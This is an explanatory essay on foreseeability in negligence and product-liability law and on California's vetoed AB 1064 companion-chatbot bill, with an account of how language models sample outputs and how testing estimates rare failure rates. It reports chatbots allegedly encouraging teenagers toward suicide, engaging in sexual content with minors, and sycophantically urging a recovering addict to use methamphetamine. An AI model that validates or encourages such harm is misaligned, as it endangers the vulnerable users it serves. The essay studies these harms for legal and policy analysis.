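# Foreseeability standards and developer liability for harmful outputs of generative AI

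## What foreseeability means in liability law and how a model produces an output

Generative AI models produce text, images and other content in reply to what a user types, and some of that content leads to injury. A chatbot may encourage a teenager to hurt himself, or state a damaging falsehood about a real person. Liability law determines whether a company must pay for the injury. That company may be the developer, which builds the model, or the operator, which offers users a product based on it. Often one company is both.

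Much of this law depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated the harm. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill that used foreseeability to decide which products a company may offer. According to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, AB 1064 would have kept companies from offering minors a companion chatbot (one designed for sustained social interaction) "foreseeably capable" of listed harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Critics had objected that no language model could pass this test, because a model's outputs are probabilistic, people keep finding new prompts that defeat its safeguards, and after any bad output a court would conclude that the company should have foreseen it. How far those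 objections hold depends on what lawyers mean by "foreseeable" and on how a model produces one reply rather than another.

### Negligence and the three jobs of foreseeability

Negligence is the usual ground of liability for accidents. The injured person, the plaintiff, must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, that the defendant breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the plaintiff suffered damage that the law compensates. A defendant breaches the duty by falling short of reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person in the same position would take against foreseeable risks. Causation requires both that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is close enough to justify liability. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause.

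Foreseeability appears in duty, breach and proximate cause, and serves a different function in each. In *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, Benjamin Zipursky (2009) refers to its "accordion-like meaning" and counts it among the murky concepts that have led people to doubt whether negligence law is coherent.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and considers foreseeability at a general level when doing so. One decision of the California Courts of Appeal (2014) quotes the Supreme Court of California's explanation in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Company* (2011) that the judge decides whether the general category of conduct is likely enough to result in the kind of harm that occurred, not whether this plaintiff's injury was foreseeable from this defendant's conduct. In *Cabral*, a truck driver had stopped beside an interstate highway to have a snack, and a man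 driving home from work veered off the road into the back of the trailer and died. To decide duty, the judge considers whether stopping a truck beside a freeway tends to lead to collisions, rather than whether anyone could have expected that particular driver to lose control at that particular spot. By the same reasoning, a judge would consider the practice of offering a conversational product to teenagers, and leave the individual conversation for later.

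Some would remove foreseeability from the question of duty entirely. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes Restatements, which are systematic statements of the law that courts often follow but are not bound by. The 2005 draft of its third Restatement on physical harm, which Zipursky analyses, disapproves of judges who dismiss a claim on the ground that no duty existed because the harm was unforeseeable. According to the draft, such a judge is really deciding whether the defendant breached a duty, which is a question for the jury.

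In deciding breach, foreseeability helps determine how much care was due. The draft lists three main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would reduce it. The jury must judge what was foreseeable from the position of a reasonable person at the time of the conduct, without hindsight. The defendant need not have foreseen the harm if a reasonable person would have. According to the draft's comments, reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how probable an injury is. On this view, a developer that never tested its model could not plead ignorance of what an ordinary test would have revealed.

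Under the draft's rule on proximate cause, defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. The standard illustration is a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. Handing over the gun was negligent, and the injury would not have happened without it, but the claim fails because what made the act negligent was the risk that the child would fire the gun. An unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Zipursky notes that it is perfectly foreseeable that a child may drop a heavy object, so the claim would succeed if foreseeability alone were enough to establish proximate cause.

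### The kind of harm and the manner in which it comes about

The best-known American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928), decided by the Court of Appeals of New York. Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train dislodged his small parcel, which was wrapped in newspaper. Fireworks inside it exploded, and the shock threw down scales many feet away. The scales struck Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for another train. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, rejected her claim because nothing about the parcel gave notice of danger to a person standing so far away, so the guards had not been negligent towards her. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that anyone who acts carelessly is liable to whoever is injured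 as a result, within the limits of proximate cause.

Cardozo added that a defendant can be liable without notice of the particular way an accident will occur, provided that the possibility of an accident is clear to an ordinarily prudent person. This qualification matters more for AI than the result of the case does. The guards escaped liability because no danger to Palsgraf was apparent at all, which is a much stronger defense than failing to foresee the details.

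The House of Lords applied the same distinction to harder facts in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in, and the younger knocked a lamp into the hole, where some of the paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded. He fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that no one would have expected the explosion, and the Scottish courts dismissed his claim for that reason, but the House of Lords allowed it. Lord Reid reasoned that a boy playing with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, and that this boy had done so, though more severely than anyone would have predicted and in an unusual way. A defendant avoids liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable.

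The rule's weak point is that no formula settles how broadly to describe a "kind" of harm. The judges in *Hughes* agreed on what had happened, but Lord Sorn, in the court below, considered an explosion a different kind of event from those the workmen should have foreseen, while Lord Jenkins, in the House of Lords, found the distinction between burning and exploding too fine. The level of description can determine whether a harm was foreseeable. Every chatbot company has known for years about replies that encourage a child to hurt himself, but practically nobody could have foreseen the specific sentences a chatbot produced after a particular three-week role-play. Both judgments favour the broader description, so a company would probably gain little by proving that it could not have predicted the exact words. It may have a better defence if something new intervened, as in Lord Reid's example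 of a ceiling that falls and upsets a tea urn. A later act by another person can also count as an intervention, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause.

### Why a foreseeable harm need not be a negligent one

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he would have found the leak, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Was the owner at fault for his absence? Judge Learned Hand answered for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) with a piece of algebra. Let P be the probability that the barge breaks away, L the gravity of the resulting injury and B the burden of adequate precautions. Failing to take the precautions is negligent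 if

B < P × L.

Suppose a company's service has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 million injury. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. The company should adopt a safeguard that removes the risk for $1,500 a year, but not one that costs $50,000. Most safeguards only reduce a risk, so the company should compare their cost with the loss they avert. If a filter cuts the probability from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000, it saves $1,500 a year on average. The company should install the filter if it costs $1,000 a year. If it costs $5,000, the company may leave it out without being negligent, even though it knows the injury is still foreseeable.

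Hand observed that every vessel will break from its moorings at some time, but he did not make every owner liable for every stray barge. The likelihood varies with the weather and the crowding of the harbour, and Hand weighed it against the burden on the bargee, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court required an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight, at a busy time in a busy port, and reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking accordingly. It left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

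Juries seldom have figures like these, and the third Restatement keeps Hand's balance without the algebra. The formula matters for its structure, which requires a plaintiff to identify a precaution that the defendant failed to take and that was worth taking. As Cardozo remarked in *Palsgraf*, showing injury alone does not make out a case. The formula is also less lenient than it may look to a company with millions of users, because a small chance of harm per conversation can become a large P over a year.

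### Strict liability and defective design

Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant was careless. American courts developed it for products because injured customers could rarely prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, traces it to Justice Roger Traynor of California, who argued in 1944 that manufacturers can anticipate and deal with hazards better than their customers can, and persuaded a majority of his court in 1963. Two years later the American Law Institute adopted the principle in section 402A of its second Restatement. The section, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes sellers liable even if they have "exercised all possible care".

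The plaintiff still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the injury. Courts distinguish manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its intended design, from design defects, which every unit shares, and from inadequate warnings. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of ten thousand, the same model has normally served all the other users too. Design defect is therefore a more natural category than manufacturing defect, if a court treats the chatbot as a product, which companies dispute.

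One of the two main tests for a design defect comes from section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under this test, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product "not reasonably safe". This brings foreseeability back into product liability, which had stopped requiring proof of carelessness. Clune describes the section as a move back towards Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which the section's drafters freely admitted.

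The other approach comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker, standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, was raising lumber on steeply sloping ground. The load seemed to tip, he jumped clear, and falling timber hit him. He blamed the absence of stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts; the maker blamed his inexperience and said that he had used the machine on terrain for which it was unsuited. The court held that a plaintiff may prove a design defect in either of two ways:

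- The product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner.
- The design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. The jury may weigh the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and the drawbacks that such a design would bring.

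The words "reasonably foreseeable manner" cover foreseeable misuse, which is use against the maker's instructions that the maker should have expected. The second test also shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer has the technical evidence. Reasonable precautions are no defence if the jury finds, in hindsight, that the design is unsafe. However, the court said it was not making manufacturers insurers against every injury from their products.

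California narrowed *Barker* in 1994. Under *Soule v. General Motors*, a plaintiff must use the risk-benefit test whenever the facts are too complex for lay jurors to judge without experts, which is probably true of any dispute about how a language model was trained. Clune counts sixteen jurisdictions that weigh risk against utility and require proof of a reasonable alternative design, and only seven states that keep the classic consumer-expectations test. Section 2(b) requires the family to identify a better filter or training method, whereas *Barker*'s second test requires the company to justify its design once the family has shown that the design caused the injury.

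### How a language model produces its words

All of these tests involve likelihood, which is also part of how a language model works. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains, training software breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words), shows a neural network an incomplete sequence, and has it predict the next token. When the prediction is wrong, the software adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called "weights", to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network imitates human writing well, and it has stored patterns from the text rather than a list of approved answers.

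The trained model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them or more, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. Take an invented case. A user writes that she cannot sleep, and the reply so far consists of the word "Try". The model might give "reading" a probability of 50%, "turning" 30% and "some" 15%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the last 5%. The program then draws one token at random according to those odds, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

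This is why the same prompt can give different answers. One draw leads to advice about books and another to advice about turning off the phone, because each later token depends on the ones before it. The operator can make the draws more predictable by lowering the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the program picks the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98% of the time at 0.5. Close to zero, it in effect always picks the top-scoring token. Even then, users may see different replies, because the model's input also includes earlier messages, stored memories and the operator's hidden instructions, and because small rounding differences between computers can change which token scores highest when the scores are close.

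The probability that a model gives a particular reply is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each given the text before it. Usually many different replies would do the same harm. There may be countless ways to encourage someone to stop eating, for example, and the chance that the model does so is the sum of the probabilities of all those replies. The failure rate is the average of that chance over conversations of a specified kind, such as those in which a teenager mentions self-harm.

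Developers first lower the probability of a harmful output through further training. They reward refusals and helpful redirections and penalise harmful replies, which shifts the model's weights so that tokens leading towards harm score lower. The effect is strongest in conversations that resemble the training examples and less certain in others. Such training can also make harmful replies more likely. The Committee traces sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, to the stage when developers tune models on human feedback. It cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did.

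None of this normally reduces the probability to zero. In the formula above, exp(z) is positive for any finite score, so every token keeps some chance of being chosen. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens before each draw, which sets their probability at that position to zero. But harmful replies consist mostly of ordinary words that are each quite likely in context, so excluding improbable tokens does not reliably prevent such replies.

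A filter adds a second barrier. It is usually a separate program that inspects the user's message or the model's reply and blocks what it classifies as harmful. If a model produces a harmful reply in one conversation out of 10,000 and the filter catches 99% of those, one in a million still gets through. An operator can block an exact phrase every time, but paraphrases can still get through. It can also rule out unreviewed replies by letting the system send only messages that a person wrote and checked beforehand, but this gives up most of what makes the product useful. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless conversations, including those of teenagers asking where to find help, and that loss is part of B in Hand's formula.

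## California's AB 1064 and the words "not foreseeably capable"

Nothing in AB 1064 set a failure rate that the law would tolerate. The bill, whose full name was the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, rested its safety test on a single sentence in section 22757.22. The enrolled text, meaning the final version that went to the governor, appears in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. An operator could offer children a companion chatbot only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour:

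1. Encouraging the child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs or alcohol, or disordered eating.
2. Offering the child mental health therapy that no licensed or credentialed professional directly supervises, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult.
3. Encouraging the child to hurt other people or break the law, for example by creating child sexual abuse material.
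4. Engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child.
5. Putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.
6. Optimising engagement in a way that overrides the safety guardrails in items 1 to 5.

An operator would have broken this rule by offering the chatbot, whether or not a harmful output followed. California's Attorney General could therefore have sued before anyone was hurt, seeking an injunction and a civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation. The bill does not define a violation, so an operator with 10,000 teenage users could owe $25,000 if a court counted the chatbot once, or $250 million if it counted every child with access. A child who suffered actual harm from a violation, or a parent or guardian on the child's behalf, could also sue to recover actual damages, attorney's fees and punitive damages.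 The bill does not specify how badly an operator must behave to owe punitive damages.

The duty applied only to operators. A developer that licensed its model to another company and offered no companion chatbot of its own had no obligations under the bill.

### Which chatbots and which users

The bill defines a companion chatbot as one that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by retaining information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. The definition requires all three features. It excludes systems used solely for customer service or internal business purposes, and those designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

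Opponents complained that this definition reached general-purpose chatbots. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's final vote, confirms that the definition covers those that simulate such relationships. Its example is the version of ChatGPT that allegedly coached 16-year-old Adam Raine towards suicide.

But a chatbot needed all three features to qualify, so a company could have avoided the "foreseeably capable" test by serving minors a version with one feature missing. The critics hardly discuss this option. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, led the opposition. In its *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), CCIA argues that almost any unsolicited question might count as "emotion-based", even a bot checking whether the user needs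 anything. That is a fair complaint about the emotional-question feature. But memory is easier to switch off, and CCIA itself acknowledges that the bill would not cover a chatbot configured to retain no context. A tutor without memory would forget last week's lesson, which is a real loss but well short of a ban.

The bill defined a "child" as any Californian under 18. Until January 1, 2027, an operator would owe the duty only to users it actually knew were children. After that date, it would owe the duty to all users except those it had reasonably determined were not children. CCIA objects that some children will foreseeably pose as adults, and that this alone would stop companies from releasing chatbots without intrusive age checks. The first part of the objection is wrong under the bill's text, because an operator that made a reasonable determination would not be liable for a teenager who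 fooled it. The concern about age checks is still valid, because a company would have to learn something about every user to make those determinations.

### From a standards board to a direct ban

Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), lists eight versions of the text between February and September 2025. The idea of foreseeable capability was in the text by April, but in a very different context.

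The April version would have created a nine-member standards board to sort children's AI products into four levels of risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the board would have weighed the likelihood and severity of "reasonably foreseeable adverse impacts" against a product's expected benefits. The most dangerous level included companion chatbots that "can foreseeably" attempt therapy, cause a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behaviour. Developers of these products would have had to take reasonable steps to keep children away from them. High-risk products would have needed assessments before and after release, and the board could have let a company correct a misclassification made reasonably and in good faith. Because the bill made an exception for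 products necessary to a child's health or safety, the committee concluded that it did not truly ban any AI product. The scheme applied Learned Hand's balance of risk against burden, with a regulator doing the balancing.

By the end of May, the bill no longer included the board. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes its replacement, a direct ban on "covered products" intended for children. Covered products included companion chatbots and systems that scored children's social behaviour. Companies had to take reasonable steps to keep children from using covered products not intended for them. The July 17 text, the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), kept both this duty and the phrase "can foreseeably do". The duty concerned who used a chatbot and never gave a company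 a defence for what the chatbot produced.

The last substantial changes came on September 5. Senators removed the other covered products, the limits on training models with children's data and the protection for whistleblowers, and added findings and a new definition of companion chatbots, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). Both houses' analyses describe this as a significant narrowing. Overall it was, but the new definition broadened the bill in one respect. The August 29 version covered a chatbot only if it maintained a persona offering companionship or therapy, according to the committee's earlier analysis, also titled *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The September definition dropped the persona requirement, so the bill could now cover ordinary assistants with a memory and a friendly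 manner.

The Senate passed the bill on September 10 by 31 to 6, and the Assembly agreed to the changes the next day by 60 to 8. In the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025), CCIA official Megan Stokes complained of "drastic" late amendments to this bill and its companion, SB 243. In a sign of the haste, CCIA's letter of September 19 still attacked the words "intended to be used", which the enrolled bill no longer contained.

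### Three readings of the phrase

The Senate floor analysis and the Assembly's concurrence analysis both repeat the phrase "not foreseeably capable" without defining it. The phrase has at least three possible meanings, which differ enormously in what they would have required of a chatbot.

#### No possibility at all

On the strictest reading, a chatbot fails if it has any chance of producing a listed behaviour. The word "capable" supports this reading, since something that happens only rarely is still something the chatbot can do. Some summaries of the bill sound equally strict. Newsday (2025) reported that companies would have had to "ensure the technology couldn't" engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Hardly any language model could meet this standard, because failure rates are almost never zero.

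The objection a lawyer would raise first, that the strict reading gives the word "foreseeably" no effect when it must have some, is weaker than it looks. The word could excuse kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, but an operator could never use that excuse because the statute lists the kinds. After *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the operator also could not plead that it did not foresee the exact wording of an output.

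The rest of the bill gives better evidence against the strict reading. In finding (l), the legislature condemned letting children use companion chatbots that "lack adequate safety protections", which implies that some chatbots have adequate ones. Item 6 refers to "required safety guardrails", and it would be odd to regulate how guardrails and engagement interact in a product that no child may use. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also described it in *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* as keeping the product from minors where it had no guardrails in place. As the sponsor, the group had an incentive to make the bill sound moderate, so its description is weaker evidence than the findings.

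#### No reasonably expected occurrence in ordinary use

On a milder reading, the test is whether a reasonable operator would expect the behaviour when children use the chatbot in the ordinary way. Under finding (l), operators must ensure that their products "do not foreseeably endanger children", which suggests a concern with actual use more than abstract capacity. The concurrence analysis also describes the bill as aimed at chatbots that "foreseeably engage in" the worst behaviours. The staff of the Assembly privacy committee wrote that analysis, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was the bill's author. The analysis is therefore good evidence of what she wanted, but weaker evidence of what the other legislators thought they were voting for.

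On this reading, it is unclear whether ordinary use includes a teenager deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. CCIA calls such attempts foreseeable, and *Barker* holds manufacturers responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses that they never intended. It is also unclear whether foreseeability should be assessed for each conversation or for all conversations together. If minors hold 20 million conversations a month with a chatbot that produces a harmful output in one conversation per million, nobody would expect a harmful output in a given conversation, but the operator should expect about 20 a month. The bill's test applies to the chatbot rather than to each conversation, which probably favours assessing them together.

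#### No occurrence that competent testing would have revealed

The remaining possibility is that foreseeability depends on what a careful company could have found out. Finding (i) supports this reading, because in it the legislature declared that safety measures work less well in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly, and that research and industry statements had confirmed this. A company that tested its chatbot only with short, blunt questions about suicide would have ignored a weakness known to its own industry. Supporters also cited tests in a letter reproduced in the concurrence analysis, where their coalition reported that Meta AI, Character.AI and other bots "easily produce" harmful sexual content and dangerous advice. If an outside group could easily produce these failures, the operators could have found them first.

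The drafting history complicates this reading, though. The April version of the bill included assessments and audits, but the enrolled version includes neither, so a court could infer that the legislature decided against treating diligent testing as compliance. The text also does not specify how much testing would be enough, which depends partly on what tests can reveal about rare events.

The testing reading seems to fit the findings best, and the strict reading seems to fit the bill as a whole worst. But a company's lawyer in October 2025 could not have promised that a court would agree. With punitive damages available, that doubt alone would have influenced what companies did.

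### The missing defence

The enrolled bill contains no express defence of reasonable care or best efforts. In section 22757.22, the word "reasonably" appears only in the age rule, so a judge might well conclude that the legislature deliberately left it out of the safety test.

Foreseeability already means what a reasonable person would foresee, but that only settles which risks count. An operator that knows of a small remaining risk and has adopted every precaution worth its cost is not negligent under Hand's formula. Under AB 1064, however, the risk is foreseeable and the chatbot is capable of the behaviour, so the operator would seem to be in breach. The bill does not mention the burden of precautions, B in the formula. AB 1064 therefore uses foreseeability without the balancing that normally goes with it in negligence law, which makes it closer to strict liability for a list of foreseeable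 failures.

### Loesel's case against the standard

Turner Loesel (2025) states the objection from probability most clearly in *California's Chatbot Law is a Technical Fantasy*, a short article for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. He argues that the bill's central flaw is its demand for "absolute certainty" from a probabilistic technology. A language model makes calculated approximations, unlike a calculator, which returns the one correct answer every time. He cites researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who hold that even the most advanced controls cannot guarantee that a model will never produce an undesirable output. He adds that a determined user can almost always find a new combination of questions that leads to a prohibited reply.

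He therefore predicts that companies facing $25,000 penalties and private lawsuits over technical limits they cannot control would rationally stop offering their tools to Californians. Young people would then move to fringe services with fewer safeguards, as he says happened when Louisiana required age checks on adult websites and traffic shifted to sites that did not comply.

Loesel assumes the strict reading without arguing for it. He also includes unhealthy emotional attachments in the prohibited content, though the September amendments had removed that item. If a court had adopted the testing reading, a probabilistic system could have passed if competent tests did not find the listed behaviours. Developers could therefore have been able to obey the bill even if his technical premises are entirely correct.

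Supporters answered by pointing to design. In finding (d) the legislature declared that the harms were "not incidental but the direct result of design choices" by companies that intentionally simulate intimacy. Other findings identify these choices as unsolicited messages, heavy personalisation from chat logs and conversations of unlimited length. The concurrence analysis adds sycophancy, citing an experiment in which researchers presented a chatbot with Pedro, an invented taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine. The chatbot urged him to take "a small hit" to get through the week. An operator can cap the length of conversations or stop rewarding flattery in training, even though its model remains probabilistic. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill punished companies for something beyond their control, but it does not establish that a company which made all these changes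 would have satisfied the bill.

Loesel also argues that once a chatbot produces something it should not, the output becomes "retroactive proof" that the developer should have foreseen it. The bill contains no such presumption. A plaintiff would have had to connect the harm to a violation, and the violation was offering a chatbot that was already foreseeably capable of the behaviour. Judges and juries would have had to decide how much a single bad output proved about what was foreseeable when the chatbot was offered. Loesel may be right about how they would decide, but he gives no argument for it.

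Supporters argued foreseeability by pointing to deaths that had already happened. The findings cite two pending lawsuits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother alleges that a chatbot groomed her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and contributed to his suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. No court had yet tested these accounts, so finding (a) goes too far in treating the harms as established. Still, after two widely reported cases, an operator could hardly call this kind of harm unimaginable. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, or of whether a particular company's chatbot would cause it.

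### The industry coalition's examples

CCIA and its allies relied more on particular conversations than on probability. In their main example, which the concurrence analysis reproduces, a teenager asks for weight-loss tips and gets an answer that would help most people, but this teenager has an eating disorder that the model has no information about. The coalition argued that the answer could count as encouraging disordered eating and that the operator would still be liable.

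Supporters replied that the bill covered only what the concurrence analysis calls a "closed list" of the most egregious behaviours. This was an improvement on the spring version, which let children sue but did not define the harm. The coalition had objected then that one parent might think Ayn Rand harmful and another Karl Marx. The closed list had largely answered that objection by September. Zachary Lilly (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, a letter for the trade association NetChoice, still calls the harms "nebulous", but that is hard to accept as a description of sexually explicit chat with children.

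The eating-disorder example remains a problem even with a closed list, because disordered eating is on the list. The better reply is that neutral nutrition advice does not "encourage" disordered eating just because the user has a disorder the speaker doesn't know about. A court would probably agree. But an operator with millions of teenage users can foresee that some of them have eating disorders, and a cautious operator might have blocked the whole subject of nutrition.

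The coalition's strongest examples concerned factual accuracy. It asked what ChatGPT should do when a seven-year-old asks whether Santa is real, or when a child asks whether a sick parent will die. Lilly went further and argued that the bill made the government the judge of truth, because chatbots would have to "prioritize factual accuracy". Those words are not in the enrolled bill. Item 5 concerns putting validation ahead of accuracy, so a chatbot would not breach it by making an honest mistake or by gently declining to predict whether a parent will recover.

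The question about Santa is harder. A chatbot that says he is real has put validating the child's belief ahead of the facts, and because the text reads "factual accuracy *or* the child's safety", the answer's harmlessness is no defence. The concurrence analysis labels this item "excessive sycophancy", but the word "excessive" is not in the text. The coalition was right about this, and the problem has nothing to do with how language models work. A legislature could fix it by limiting the item to validation that endangers the child.

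The coalition concluded from these examples, the breadth of the definition and the size of the penalties that minors would lose access to personalised tutors, translation tools and general-purpose models. Some of its figures are less convincing. CCIA warns in its letter that the state could lose up to $40 billion a year in tax revenue, but this assumes that California would miss most of the economic gains from AI, which is a strange assumption because the bill did not restrict what adults could use.

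Both trade groups also raised the First Amendment. CCIA cited the Supreme Court decision that struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A list of things that a chatbot must not encourage looks very much like a rule about content, though the Assembly committee had argued in April that the restrictions were content-neutral. No court had to decide the question, because the governor vetoed the bill.

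### What the governor objected to

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. The only reason he gave in his message, which the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) reprints in full, was that the bill restricted conversational AI so broadly that it could unintentionally amount to "a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He wrote that adolescents have to learn how AI works and how to judge what it produces, which they cannot do if the law keeps them from using it. He called the interactions that the bill addressed "abhorrent" and promised to work with legislators on another bill the following year.

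Newsom's veto message does not officially confirm that no language model could pass the test. In it, he did not mention probability, adversarial prompts or retroactive proof, and he did not discuss the phrase "foreseeably capable" beyond paraphrasing the bill. He may have accepted Loesel's prediction that companies would withdraw, but he could have reached the same conclusion from the wide definition, the vague fifth item or the uncapped penalties. His phrase "broad restrictions" suggests he was worried more about the bill's scope than about what engineers can achieve.

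Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, notes that the veto message echoed trade groups' warnings about educational products. Bauer-Kahan disputed those warnings, telling Axios that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses (*California's next AI chatbots fight*). Her statement came after the veto, so it is poor evidence of what the text meant, though it fits finding (l). Axios asked Newsom's office what changes would satisfy him and got no answer.

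Governor Newsom had signed a narrower bill, SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to maintain protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. AB 1064 had passed both houses with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature did not override it, and CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025) lists the bill as failed. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed industry pressure and promised to bring back a strengthened bill in 2026.

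## What testing can predict about rare harmful outputs

Loesel's argument from probability relies on a warning in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) that no control can rule out every "undesirable" output. The primer, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, covers the main controls, from editing a model's training text to filtering its replies.

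The warning still holds after three years of better models, and it counts against AB 1064 on the strictest reading of the bill. It has little bearing on the milder readings because it doesn't include how often undesirable outputs occur. In the primer, "undesirable" also covers factual errors and bias, which makes it much broader than any term in the bill. A chatbot could get facts wrong every day and still almost never draw a child into sexual role-play.

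Loesel also omits the primer's point about frequency. Ji and colleagues write that success may be "a matter of degree", measured by how often a model produces bad text, and they predict that undesirable outputs will continue despite developers' best efforts. It is odd to cite that prediction as proof that nobody could foresee such outputs.

The objection confuses predicting that some harmful outputs will occur with predicting the details of each one. A fire insurer cannot name the houses that will burn next year, but it can estimate how many will and set its premiums accordingly. Similarly, a chatbot company may know that some replies next month will encourage self-harm without knowing which users will receive them, when, or in what words. Negligence law generally requires only the first kind of foresight, as the burned boy's case against the Post Office showed. The randomness of outputs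 therefore supports the objection only if the failure rate cannot be estimated in advance.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Suppose that every conversation has the same small probability p of producing a harmful output, and that conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. A single conversation passes without failure with probability 1 − p. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, N conversations all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

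1 − (1 − p)^N,

and the average number of failures is N × p.

Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a failure and that the service handles 100 million conversations a day. The company should expect ten failures a day, and a day with none about once in 22,000 days. If it runs 30,000 test conversations before release, its chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^30,000, or about 0.3%.

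Specialists sometimes confuse the chance of at least one failure with the expected number of failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and treat both quantities as equal to one. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one is only about 63%, because some days have more than one failure and others have none.

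What may the company conclude from a test with no failures? It can look for the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean result. That rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of tests. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". The table applies it to the same invented service.

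| Test conversations | Chance of seeing a failure if p is 1 in 10 million | Highest rate consistent with a clean test (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 30 million | 95% | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

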